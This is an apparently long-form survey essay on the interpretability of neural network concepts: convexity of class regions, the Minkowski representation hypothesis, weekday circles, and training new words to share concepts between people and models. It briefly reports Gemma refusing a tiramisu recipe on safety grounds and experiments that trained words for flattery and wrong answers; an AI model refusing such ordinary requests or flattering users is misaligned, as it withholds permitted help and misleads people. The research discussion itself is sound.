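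*h*<sub>1</sub> = max(0, 3 − *x*) and *h*<sub>2</sub> = max(0, *x* − 7),

and let it accept a fruit when *h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub> is more than 0.5. It then accepts everything below 2.5 and everything above 7.5, so on the scale of *x* the category is in two pieces. In the plane of *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub>, it is everything on one side of a straight line, which is convex.

But a fruit at *x* = 1 is at (2, 0) in that plane, a fruit at *x* = 9 is at (0, 2), and the point halfway between them is (1, 1). No fruit can produce (1, 1), because it would need to have *x* = 2 and *x* = 8 at the same time. The Euclidean measure still counts that point as a member of the category. With enough data, the graph measure follows real fruit from (2, 0) to (0, 2) through (0, 0), where the network classifies fruit as outside the category, so the score drops below 100%.

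### Convexity and later learning

People can usually extend a concept to new cases after seeing a few examples, and Gärdenfors thought convexity helped to explain this. If convexity also helps networks generalize, classes that are more convex before fine-tuning should be easier to learn during it. Jensen (2025), in *Peeking inside AI brains*, an announcement from the Technical University of Denmark, makes the strong claim that "the more convex the regions are, the better the model will learn" a specialist task.

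The data support a weaker claim, that classes that are more convex before fine-tuning tend slightly to have higher recall afterwards. Recall is the share of a class's members that the network labels correctly. In their 2023 preprint, Tětková and colleagues found that its correlation with convexity was 0.22 for graph convexity and 0.24 for Euclidean convexity, so convexity accounts for about 5% of the variation in recall.

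The version that Tětková and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2025 gives different figures for graph convexity. A straight-line fit explains 7% of the variation among the 1,000 classes of photographs, 12% for newsgroup topics, 18% for blood cells and less than 1% for spoken digits. It explains 69% for movement, but that fit is based on only four points. When all five kinds of data are combined, with only 50 of the photograph classes included, it explains 27%.

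The pooled figure is hard to interpret. Convexity scores depend on the number of classes, and the researchers warn against comparing them across kinds of data. Some of the 27% may therefore reflect differences between kinds of data, such as photographs and blood cells, rather than between classes. The figure for photographs alone seems the most reliable, because it is based on a thousand classes from one network. It suggests that convexity has a real but small connection with how well a network learns a class.

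### Convexity and human similarity

A network's regions could all be convex and still make little sense to people because of how they are arranged. For example, the network might keep apples, lemons, cars and aeroplanes in four convex regions but put the apples next to the cars.

Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, compared convexity with human judgments of similarity from a task in which people see three pictures and pick the odd one out. For a network, the researchers found the two pictures with the most similar activation vectors and counted the third as its choice. Random guessing would match people's choices a third of the time. People match each other 67% of the time, which is about the best a network could do.

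They tested three families of image model, each in two sizes, and measured the graph convexity of 27 broad human categories of object. Fine-tuning changed the last layer as follows:

| Model | Convexity before | Convexity after | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT base | 56.5% | 72.5% | 34.7% | 41.3% |
| ViT large | 58.7% | 68.3% | 34.5% | 44.6% |
| BEiT base | 20.5% | 64.8% | 37.0% | 38.4% |
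| BEiT large | 20.2% | 71.7% | 37.0% | 36.3% |
| data2vec base | 40.2% | 66.3% | 41.2% | 33.7% |
| data2vec large | 57.7% | 71.8% | 41.8% | 35.3% |

Convexity rose in every model, by 27 points on average, while agreement with people rose by less than one point on average and fell in three of the six. The smaller data2vec model ended up with fairly convex human categories, though its similarity judgments were hardly better than guessing. It separated the categories well but arranged them in a way people would not recognize. This is understandable, since training a classifier does not reward placing apples nearer to lemons than to cars.

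In the first half of the layers, however, Dorszewski and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between convexity and agreement. In the second half, the correlation was 0.4 before fine-tuning and −0.54 after. They suggest that networks build up concepts in the early layers, where human-like similarities are useful, and then process them for a particular task. That may be right, but convexity and agreement both rise with depth in the early layers, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other.

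They also tried to improve agreement directly by fitting an affine map to the activation vectors so that similarities better matched people's choices. In the last layer of the models without fine-tuning, agreement rose by 13.7 points and graph convexity by 3.1. In the fine-tuned models, agreement rose by 14.1 points and graph convexity fell by 2.5. Euclidean convexity wouldn't have changed if the map was invertible. A network's agreement with people could therefore rise from chance to fair without any change in its Euclidean convexity.

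### Activations as sums of convex mixtures

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, propose that convexity describes how a whole layer is organized, not just single classes. They studied DINOv2, a vision model from Meta trained on unlabeled pictures. It cuts each picture into patches and produces an activation vector for each patch.

Fel and colleagues began by training a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 dictionary entries. Some entries were almost exact opposites, such as one for white shirts and one for black shirts, and others formed tight clusters, so they did not look like independent directions. The patches of a single picture also lay on a smooth, connected surface with few dimensions, even after the researchers removed information about each patch's position. These findings led them to look for a different structure.

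They call their proposal the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis. It starts from archetypes, which are fixed points in activation space, and sorts them into groups. One group might contain archetypes for kinds of animal, another for colours, another for positions in the picture. Within a group, a patch is a weighted average of the archetypes, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Its activation vector is the sum of these averages over a few active groups:

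*h* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *z<sub>ij</sub>* *a<sub>ij</sub>*, with *z<sub>ij</sub>* ≥ 0 and Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *z<sub>ij</sub>* = 1 for each active group *i*,

where *a<sub>ij</sub>* is archetype *j* of group *i* and *z<sub>ij</sub>* is its weight.

For example, let the animal group contain "rabbit" at (1, 0) and "fox" at (5, 0), and let the position group contain "left" at (0, 1) and "right" at (1, 4). A patch that is three quarters rabbit and one quarter fox gets (2, 0) from the animal group. If it is halfway across the picture, it gets (0.5, 2.5) from the position group. Its activation vector is the sum of these, (2.5, 2.5). The set of all such sums, one point from each group, is called a Minkowski sum, and here it is a parallelogram.

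In a sparse autoencoder, the amount of an entry can grow without limit, but under this hypothesis each group covers a bounded convex region with the archetypes at its corners. Fel and colleagues present this as a version of Gärdenfors's theory, with the groups as regions and the archetypes as prototypes. The fit isn't perfect, because a prototype in Gärdenfors's theory is usually a central example, while an archetype is an extreme one. The hypothesis also doesn't require the groups to match human domains, so a group could mix colour with depth.

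The main theoretical argument is that attention produces sums of this kind. DINOv2 and most language models are transformers, in which attention heads carry information between the parts of an input. For each patch, a head does the following:

1. It computes a vector, called a value, for every patch in the picture.
2. It uses softmax to assign each value a weight, so the weights are positive and add up to 1.
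3. It outputs the weighted average of the values, which must lie in the convex region that has the values as its corners.

The layer multiplies each head's output by a matrix and adds the results. The matrix changes the region's corners but keeps the region convex, and adding one point from each region gives a point in their Minkowski sum.

This proof resembles the softmax theorem and has the same weakness, since it would apply to a transformer with random weights. It covers only the attention heads, not the nonlinear layers between them. The corners in the proof are the values for one picture, and they change with the next picture. An archetype for "rabbit" is useful only if it stays roughly the same across pictures, and the proof doesn't show that it does.

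Fel and colleagues therefore also looked for signs of the structure in DINOv2. They report three, and describe the evidence as preliminary:

- A straight line between two patches' activation vectors soon leaves the area where real activations lie, but a route through neighbouring activations stays close to it.
- Weighted averages of about ten archetypes per picture reconstruct its patches at least as well as the sparse autoencoder does.
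- When the researchers sort the archetypes by which ones are active together, they fall into groups.

I expect the straight-line result to count against the simplest form of the hypothesis. A Minkowski sum of convex regions is convex, so a straight line between two of its points never leaves it. The hypothesis can accommodate the result, either because different pictures may use different groups and a union of convex regions need not be convex, or because the real activations might be spread unevenly within a convex region. But under either explanation, the result doesn't favour the hypothesis over other curved arrangements.

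The reconstruction result is more impressive, since few sets of points in 768 dimensions lie close to a region with only ten corners. But the comparison with the sparse autoencoder isn't quite fair, because the archetypes fit a single picture at a time, while the autoencoder has to use one dictionary for all pictures.

If the hypothesis is right, steering towards an archetype should help only until the activation reaches it, because anything further is outside the region. Fel and colleagues suggest this could explain why results often get worse when researchers steer too strongly along a direction, as when Gemma 2 did nothing but repeat "school".

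The hypothesis also implies that a layer's activations alone are not enough to recover its concepts. Suppose the activations fill a hexagon with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, −1). This hexagon is the sum of two triangles, one with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the other its mirror image through the origin. It is also the sum of three line segments parallel to its sides. A researcher who saw only the hexagon could therefore conclude either that the layer has two groups of three archetypes or that it has three groups of two. Fel and colleagues prove that such decompositions are generally not unique, and recommend using attention weights and earlier layers to choose among them.

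### Weekdays in a circle

Some of the best-understood structures in language models aren't convex. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped the dictionary entries of sparse autoencoders by direction and looked at what each group represented. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found groups in which the days of the week formed a circle in calendar order, and others in which the months did.

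To find out whether models use such circles, the researchers asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Mistral got 31 of 49 right and Llama got 29. On similar questions about months, Mistral got 125 of 144 right and Llama got 143. The researchers then moved the activation for the starting day to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the entire activation vector. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the results suggest that the angle encodes the day.

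Each of the seven days takes up a wedge of about 51 degrees, and Saturday and Sunday together take up a wedge of 103 degrees. These regions are all convex. Monday to Friday takes up 257 degrees, more than half the circle, so its region is not convex. If Monday is at 0 degrees and Friday at 206, the point halfway between them is close to the centre at an angle of 283 degrees, which is between Saturday and Sunday. Following the circle instead of a straight line still leaves the region non-convex, because the shortest way from Friday to Monday is through the weekend.

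In this plane, then, "weekend" is convex and "working day" isn't, though people understand both equally well. A model might represent working days separately somewhere else. But the circle is one of the easier things to understand inside a language model, and nobody needed its categories to be convex to understand it. The circle as a whole isn't convex either, since its centre doesn't correspond to any day.

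Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation a little towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifts it towards Tuesday. They took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this idea on Llama 3.1 8B and two other models and reached a different conclusion. The time of day shifted the activation by at most 6 degrees around the circle, and phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it by about as much. When they moved the activation halfway to the next day, the model's prediction of the hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large step off the plane of the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. So the model represents the time of day, but it doesn't use the positions between days on the circle to do so.

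The gaps between the days don't represent uncertainty either. For a sentence such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations stayed near the line from the centre of the circle to one of the two days. As the sentence became less certain, they moved inwards along that line rather than around the circle. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted the effect of context, activations from ordinary web text formed seven clusters with little between them. They concluded that the days behave more like seven separate states than like points on a continuous ring.

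If nothing real lies between two days, checking whether a region contains everything between them is a weak test. Each day's cluster could appear convex only because it is compact. Weekdays may be a special case, since people also treat them as separate things. Gupta and colleagues leave concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, to later work. They also caution that their measure of which activations are realistic is not fully understood.

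Regions can also fail to be convex because they come in several pieces. A common kind of unit outputs zero on one side of a flat boundary, and its output rises steadily on the other. Many such boundaries cut the space into convex pieces, and a class can be any collection of these pieces. Tětková and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network in which three boundaries cut a plane into seven pieces. Its "elephant" class is scattered and has a graph score of 50%, while its "zebra" class is connected and scores 100%.

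Something similar seems to happen in real networks. In the first layer of the network for wrist-sensor data, each class appeared to split into several clusters. This makes sense for a class like light physical activity, which presumably includes both washing dishes and strolling. A person could understand such a class by learning its pieces one at a time, much as they understand that "red or green" covers two kinds of apple.

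### How much convexity helps

Convexity isn't enough to make a concept understandable, and neither Tětková and colleagues nor Fel and colleagues claim that it is. Even a probe with random weights marks out a convex region, because the vectors above its cut-off all lie on one side of a flat boundary. There are infinitely many such regions, and almost none would mean anything to a person or have a particular role in the network. The working days show that convexity isn't necessary either.

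A convex region can still be useful even if its dimensions don't match human ones. If two activations belong to the region, so does every activation between them. In the fruit network, someone who finds that 1.6 and 2.4 units of A both give "banana" can predict that 2.0 will too, without testing it.

Convexity helps less in a real layer because the layer has so many dimensions. Tětková and colleagues had 50 photographs for each class in their test set, and the points between 50 vectors fill at most 49 dimensions out of 768. A new photograph's vector will almost never fall exactly between the old ones, so convexity guarantees nothing about it. Convexity may still suggest a good guess if activations stay close to a surface with few dimensions, as they seem to in DINOv2.

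Convexity might also help researchers find concepts they have no labels for, by helping them choose between possible groupings. In the published version of their work, Tětková and colleagues sorted the activations of 5,000 photographs into clusters in 24 ways, without using the labels. The groupings with more convex clusters tended to match the human categories better, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.91 on two measures of agreement. Some of the clustering methods favour convex clusters by design, though, so a high convexity score wouldn't prove that the network treats the cluster as a unit.

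A compact region is perhaps most useful because it has typical and extreme members that researchers can show to people. For an archetype in DINOv2, they could collect the patches closest to it, along with patches at various distances towards another archetype in the same group. A person could then learn from a graded set of examples, even if no word fitted any of them. But people compare pictures by their own sense of similarity, and the fine-tuned data2vec models matched those judgments only slightly more often than chance. Examples that are ordered inside the network may therefore look random to a person.

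## The view that people can learn a machine's concepts

Examples that look random to a person at first may look orderly after enough practice. If so, a network's concepts don't need to match human dimensions or have a particular shape to be interpretable, because people can learn them, as students learn the difference between mass and weight. Hewitt and colleagues defend this view in their 2025 position paper and propose coining new words as the first step.

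### Human concepts and machine concepts

The main diagram in Been Kim's 2022 paper has two overlapping circles. H contains the concepts people have, and M contains those a machine has. For the fruit network, "leaf" belongs in the overlap, "green" only in H, and direction A only in M.

A more famous candidate for the machine-only part is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game of Go against Lee Sedol in 2016. In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023) suggested that people can perhaps explain the move in hindsight, with pages of detail, but don't know how to generalize it. By the learning test, they haven't learned the concept behind it.

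On this view, interpretability is a communication problem, because people must convey their concepts to the machine and learn the machine's. Kim compares this to explaining the Korean word "jeong", a non-romantic affection that is more than liking and less than love, and only grows with time. A foreigner has to learn a good deal about Korean culture to understand it. Kim expects the gap between people and machines to be wider than the gap between cultures, since people everywhere at least have families and want to survive.

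Hewitt and colleagues expect machine concepts to differ from human ones even where the two overlap. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose activity correlated reasonably well with whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would rather call its concept sentiment<sub>M</sub>, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways. Feature B in the fruit network might likewise respond to green ribbon as well as to leaves.

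This is plausible, but it makes the diagram less useful. If no concept is exactly the same for people and machines, the overlap is empty, and "leaf" is as much a machine concept as A is. In practice, the difference between two concepts matters according to how often they give different answers. If sentiment<sub>M</sub> and human sentiment agreed on 99 texts out of 100, the word "sentiment" would be accurate enough for most purposes.

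### Why they want new words

Differing concepts are one of three problems that Hewitt and colleagues hope new words will ease. Another is finding the right level of abstraction. A full list of a network's calculations is exact but far too detailed to be useful. "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a positional advantage" is short but too vague for anyone to predict what the chess program will do next. Words that survive in a language tend to fall between these extremes. They are more general than a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would be, and more specific than "thing".

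The many speakers of a natural language find the right level of abstraction for a word through long use, but a researcher who trains a new word on a chosen set of examples has to guess that level in advance.

The remaining problem is confirmation bias, since researchers like to find human concepts in networks. Kim's talk gives the example of saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier's decision. In 2018 Kim and others found that a trained network's maps looked virtually the same after they randomized its weights. Kim blamed such failures on pretending that M and H are the same.

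The position paper raises another possibility, that the maps do show machine concepts but people and their measures can't detect them. This seems less likely, because a network with random weights hasn't learned any concepts for a map to show. The whole approach also carries a danger, because a new word may keep researchers from reading human concepts into a network but makes it easier to read in machine concepts that the network doesn't have.

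### Concepts within reach

A new word helps only if the learner can learn the concept it names. Hewitt and colleagues call this condition proximity and take it from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who described a zone between what learners can do alone and what they can do with help from a teacher or a more capable peer. The researchers who taught AlphaZero's chess concepts to people chose four top grandmasters because the concepts were more likely to be in their zone than in anyone else's.

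Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the components found by mechanistic interpretability may fail this condition, because the methods for finding them ignore what people can learn. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) allows that some concepts may be impossible for anyone to understand. It distinguishes machine concepts that people could grasp with effort or a good explanation from "alien concepts", which are effectively untranslatable.

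The condition is sensible but hard to apply in advance. If a trainee still can't recognize direction A after a month, the trainee may be unable to learn it, or the teaching may have been bad. Learning one concept may also prepare a person to learn another that they couldn't have learned before.

Better teaching might extend the range of machine concepts people can learn. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model act as the tutor, tracking what the student knows, setting puzzles just beyond that, and answering questions. They concede that conversation may miss important behaviour and is poorly suited to models that may be deceptive. They add that even a cooperative model has little insight into why it behaves as it does.

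### How to train a new word

A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every word or part of a word in its vocabulary. Hewitt and colleagues create a new word in four steps:

1. They add the word to the vocabulary and give it a starting embedding, either random or copied from an existing word.
2. They put the word into ordinary prompts, such as "Give me a ~short answer", where ~short is the new word.
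3. For each prompt, they collect a chosen answer, which shows the concept, and a rejected answer, which doesn't.
4. They adjust the new embedding to make the chosen answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely, and leave every other number in the model fixed.

Let *c* be the change in the log-probability of a chosen answer since training began, and *r* the change for the rejected answer. One version of the method minimizes

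−log σ(0.2(*c* − *r*)) − log σ(0.2*c*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>).

At the start *c* and *r* are both 0, and the total is 1.39. If *c* rises to 5 and *r* falls to −5, the total drops to 0.44. The second term is included because the first could shrink even if both answers became less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability fell faster.

In Mistral 7B, this trains 4,096 numbers out of about seven billion. The rest of the model stays the same, so the model handles prompts without the new word exactly as before.

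Hewitt and colleagues tried the method on Google's Gemma in three small experiments. Two of them tested whether people could convey a human concept to the model. When asked to ensure that an answer had 400 to 600 words, or 600 to 1,000, Gemma never did so on the test questions. When the researchers replaced "ensure" with a new word, many more answers had the right length. The prompt still gave the length in plain English, so the problem was apparently more that Gemma didn't act on the concept of 600 words than that it lacked the concept.

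The other human concept was diversity, tested by having Gemma guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the number within ten tries 69% of the time, and within forty tries more than 99% of the time. Gemma strongly favoured 5 and 7, so even after a hundred tries its chance was only about 20%, close to the 2 in 9 it would have if it guessed only those two numbers. A new word for "diverse" made its guesses much more varied and greatly improved its odds.

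Only the experiment on response quality conveyed a concept from machine to human. The researchers had Gemma score several of its own answers to each question, then trained a word, good<sub>M</sub>, on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Gemma gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5 to the answers it produced when asked for "extremely good<sub>M</sub>" ones, and 3.2 when asked for "extremely not good<sub>M</sub>" ones. When the request was for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma wrote an effusive recipe with the first phrase and refused on safety grounds with the second.

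The refusal shows that Gemma rates its own refusals low, but a reader learns this from the answer, which is in ordinary English, not from the word. The difference in scores is also small, and asking in plain English for an "extremely good" answer might have raised the scores as much.

### Asking a model what its new word means

In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) looked for a more direct way to convey a machine's concepts to people. They trained new words for seven concepts in Gemma 3 4B and then asked the model what the words meant.

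They asked Gemma twelve questions about each new word, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the replies into one instruction. They tested the instruction by using it in place of the new word and measuring its effect, and also tested single words that Gemma offered as synonyms. In the table, 0% is Gemma's normal behaviour and 100% is the behaviour in the training examples. Normal answers averaged 787 words and the short training answers 90, so the 105% for short answers means about 55 words.

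| Concept | New word | Instruction | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

It is surprising that this works, since the training examples contained only answers and no descriptions of them. Hewitt's blog post about the work, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, says that nobody has yet characterized when it works.

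An instruction can score well and still misdescribe the concept. The wrong answers in the training data came from a request for factually wrong or fatally flawed answers. The instruction derived from Gemma's replies instead calls for a randomly chosen word or a random string of characters, without complete sentences. It scores 127% because a judge rates the answers it produces as even more wrong than the training examples. A person who relied on this instruction would expect the trained word to produce gibberish, although the researchers had trained it on incorrect answers.

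The synonyms are even less reliable. The embeddings for wrong answers and for frequent use of "like" both began as copies of the embedding for "single". Gemma's synonyms for the first were "small", "tiny", "little", "mini" and "micro", and its synonyms for the second included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". These words reflect the starting point more than the concepts learned in training.

In an early test, Gemma gave "lack" as an odd synonym for the single-sentence word. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, the median fell from 37 to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym. It may be a small example of something in M but not H, though it would help to know how many other odd words have the same effect. Asking for "a text answer" also cut the length by more than half, while "a record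 answer" had no effect.

All seven are human concepts that fit into a short English request, so these results don't show that the method can reveal a concept people lack. Barez and colleagues say the search for machine concepts without a human counterpart is underexplored.

The follow-up came closest with a word for answers that Gemini finds more probable than a reference answer, a quality people have no ready sense of. The new word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt gave five examples instead. However, a word trained for short answers produced them 72% of the time, so the "probable" word may work largely by shortening answers. It did have some other effect, because adding it to a word for answers with many numbers raised the share of probable answers from 10% to 24%, even though hardly any answers were short in either case.

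### Are new words necessary?

Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be able to describe any unfamiliar concept, if the description can be as long as necessary. They still argue for new words, because long descriptions are cumbersome and short words combine easily. For example, saying "house" is easier than describing a house every time, and the word can be combined with another to make "houseboat".

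This gives up a lot. The title of their position paper says that we can't understand AI with our existing vocabulary, but the reply says only that it would be inconvenient. Later experiments suggest that, for simple concepts, it isn't even very inconvenient:

- Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained two words in Mistral 7B. On the scale used above, the word for short answers reached 95.5% and a plain instruction 94.8%. For answers suited to children, the word reached 69% and the instruction 86%.
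- Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, trained a word for "hallucinations", meaning invented answers, from 20 paragraphs of definitions. Telling Llama 3.1 8B not to generate them reduced invented answers from 28.7% to 21.9%. With the ordinary English word in the same instruction, the figure was 19.1%.

New words don't always combine well. When Park and colleagues asked for an answer that was both short and suited to children, the score for suitability to children fell from 69% to 23%. The problem may be fixable, because a follow-up by Hewitt and colleagues raised the average score for pairs of words from 52% to 76% by training on more varied prompts.

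The point about brevity has better support. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) gave language models three examples of the logical operation XOR, which outputs 1 if two bits differ and 0 otherwise. Adding the name "XOR" improved accuracy much more than adding a description. Neither helped with the opposite operation, XNOR, whose name is much rarer in writing. A name is useful to a model after enough exposure to it, and the same is presumably true of people.

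Another objection is that the gap between human and machine concepts will close by itself as models grow, perhaps because networks converge on similar representations. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap could seem to narrow while machines catch up with people, but that superhuman machines will probably widen it. This doesn't quite follow, because a machine can outperform people without using new concepts. A pocket calculator is superhuman at multiplication and uses no concept that people lack. A chess program could win by looking further ahead with familiar concepts. Superhuman performance makes new concepts more likely, but researchers would still have to show that a machine has them.

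They also consider the objection that a complete map of a network's circuits would be enough. They doubt that such maps will scale, and note that biologists have mapped every neural connection in the worm *C. elegans* without meaningfully understanding the worm. The comparison is a little unfair, because researchers know the exact weight of every connection in an artificial network and can change any of them and rerun the network. The fruit network is a better example, because its map is complete and direction A is still unexplained. But a map is more useful than a vocabulary for someone who wants to rule out hidden behaviour, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge when they recommend inspecting a model's internals in high-stakes cases.

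### Does steering with a word show understanding?

Hewitt and colleagues count a new word as a success if people can use it to communicate something useful, such as control over the model's answers. Many of these words succeed by that standard. But, as with direction A, showing that a word passes the control test does not show that it passes the learning test. If a program picked the chosen and rejected answers by a feature that nobody can describe, people could still use the resulting word to get more of that feature without knowing what it was.

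People wouldn't learn much from the embedding itself. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) reports that when researchers train a prompt as a list of numbers and then look up the nearest real words, the words often seem irrelevant to the task. It proposes that for any text, even one describing a different task, some trained prompt lies close to that text and works almost as well as the best one.

Kim and colleagues suggest a form of the learning test in which a person predicts how the machine would classify new examples. For good<sub>M</sub>, we could show someone pairs of answers and ask which one Gemma would score higher, but some of their success would come from their own taste. Suppose a person agrees with Gemma on 70 of 100 pairs by picking the answer they think is better, then gets 85 right after a week of practice with good<sub>M</sub>. Only the improvement of 15 pairs is evidence of learning.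 A stricter test would use just the 30 pairs on which the person's taste and Gemma's scores disagree, because taste alone would get all of them wrong.

None of these experiments with new words included such a test. They measured models' outputs with word counts and automated judges. Kim and colleagues suggest that language models could stand in for human learners while researchers develop their methods, since studies with people are slow and expensive. Results from these substitutes might be misleading, because one model may learn another's concepts more easily than a person would. Gemini, like Gemma, gave short answers when asked for "a lack answer", but few people would have known to do that.

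## The view that some features cannot be put in human terms

Pierucci and colleagues argue that a language model may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They want researchers to take seriously the possibility that people could practise with an unfamiliar feature and never get better at recognizing it.

The view that some features cannot be put in human terms is different from the claim that AI systems will be cleverer than people or have strange goals, because people could describe the skill or the goal in ordinary words. It is also different from the claim that AI will have new ideas, because a new idea can combine familiar ones. Anyone who knows what women and fish are can understand what a mermaid would be, even though nobody has ever met one.

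### Identifying a feature without interpreting it

Pierucci and colleagues distinguish identifying a feature from interpreting it, which researchers often do together. Researchers have identified a feature when they know how to locate it, reproduce its pattern of activation and change it with stable effects, and they have interpreted it when they can say in human terms what it represents. In the fruit network, the researchers have identified direction A, because they know its coordinates and what adding it does, but they haven't interpreted it.

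Pierucci and colleagues call a distinction a xeno-representation if a model represents and uses it but people can't adequately relate it to their own concepts. They suggest three signs by which researchers could recognize one:

- They can find the same internal structure again across a defined range of contexts.
- Changing it affects the model's computation or behaviour.
- Attempts to say what it means give weak or unstable answers, although the structure itself stays the same.

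Suppose five people study the passages that activate a feature and give five unrelated descriptions, yet the feature keeps responding to the same passages and having the same effect. That feature would be a candidate for one that cannot be put in human terms. The disagreement alone would be weak evidence, because labels for familiar features can also be unreliable.

Which features count as xeno-representations depends largely on the word "adequate", which Pierucci and colleagues never define precisely. They include an imagined feature that makes distant words more likely to share some detail of spelling, even though they say people could describe it completely. The term therefore covers both features for which people have no ready concept and features that people could not express at all.

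Direction A shows why it is hard to tell which features can be put in human terms. For the four fruits, the amount of A is 1, plus 2 if the fruit is yellow, plus 3 if it is long, minus 4 if it is both. This formula describes A in human terms and is exactly right for all four fruits, but a formula with four adjustable numbers can match any four values, so it only restates the cases. It would be a real interpretation if it also predicted the amount of A for a fifth fruit, such as a papaya. A reasonable standard is that a description is adequate if people can use it to predict the feature on inputs they haven't seen.

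### Whether an untranslatable concept makes sense

Some philosophers would doubt that a concept could be untranslatable. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) attributes to Donald Davidson the view that if aliens aren't much like us, whatever they do can't count as a language. Someone who agreed might say that a feature with no counterpart in human thought doesn't represent anything.

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, argue that some features may be impossible to put in human terms. They imagine feeding a system medical records, weather data, crime reports and other data to find out why people in some community are dying younger. The system finds a crucial factor and points to a few hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor may be a disease nobody has named yet, or it may not fit categories such as "disease"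 or "violence", so that people would hardly know what sort of thing to look for.

Cappelen and Dever imagine an opponent who replies that the methods developed by Davidson and W. V. O. Quine can always produce some translation. They answer that people might find that no human category sorts things as the machine does. They also point out that the methods work by attributing beliefs and desires to the speaker, which a machine might not have.

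The first answer matters more for features, because a feature only has to sort inputs. But it doesn't show that some features cannot be put in human terms. People can combine their categories into long descriptions, so a feature that matches no single category might still have a good description. Davidson's point is mostly about what deserves to be called a concept, and a feature that changes a model's output will do so whether or not philosophers agree that it means something.

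Cappelen and Dever don't think such contents would end communication. People could look for the nearest concept of their own or adopt a new word, such as "gloobish", for whatever the machine puts in the class. A person could then refer to the class without understanding it, as with the new words in Gemma.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes the opposite conjecture, called the principle of explanatory optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence in some class, given enough time, good explanations and memory aids. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. The paper offers no argument for either form, but compares the idea to the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other.

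The comparison isn't very reassuring, because a person could work through the fruit network's arithmetic with a pencil and get every label right without learning what A stands for. Interpretability research also may not need the conjecture to be true, although the paper treats the weak form as essential to the field. Pierucci and colleagues would, if necessary, use features they can't interpret to monitor and constrain a model.

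### The cardinality argument

Pierucci and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that there are more possible distinctions among a model's states than people could ever describe. They treat a property as a set of activation vectors. "More than 1.5 units of A", for example, is the set of all vectors for which that is true. The argument goes like this:

1. Every description, whether in English, mathematics or computer code, is a finite string of symbols from a fixed alphabet.
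2. All such strings fit into one endless list, with the shortest first and strings of equal length in alphabetical order. The descriptions are therefore countable.
3. If activations can be any real numbers, there are infinitely many vectors, and by a theorem of Georg Cantor no list can include every set of them.
4. Some sets of vectors therefore have no description.

Step 3 holds because we can define a set of vectors that no description in the list fits. Let *d*<sub>1</sub>, *d*<sub>2</sub>, *d*<sub>3</sub> and so on be the descriptions in the list that pick out sets of vectors, and let *z*<sub>1</sub>, *z*<sub>2</sub>, *z*<sub>3</sub> and so on be different vectors, one for each description. Let *S* be the set of every *z*<sub>n</sub> that is not in the set *d*<sub>n</sub> describes. For each *n*, *S* differs from the set *d*<sub>n</sub> describes over *z*<sub>n</sub>, so no description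 in the list fits *S*. This definition of *S* is not itself a description in the language, because it relies on a complete account of what every description in the language picks out, and the language can't contain that account.

The proof is correct, but it shows very little about neural networks because it applies just as well to the minute hand of a clock. If the hand can point in infinitely many directions, some sets of directions have no description, but this doesn't make clocks hard to understand.

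A real network also has only finitely many states, because computers store numbers with limited precision. If each of the three numbers in the fruit network's vector takes 16 bits, there are 2<sup>48</sup> possible vectors, or about 280 trillion. *N* vectors can form 2<sup>*N*</sup> sets, and each set has a finite description that marks every vector as "in" or "out". For a set chosen at random, this description usually can't be shortened, and it would fill about 35 terabytes.

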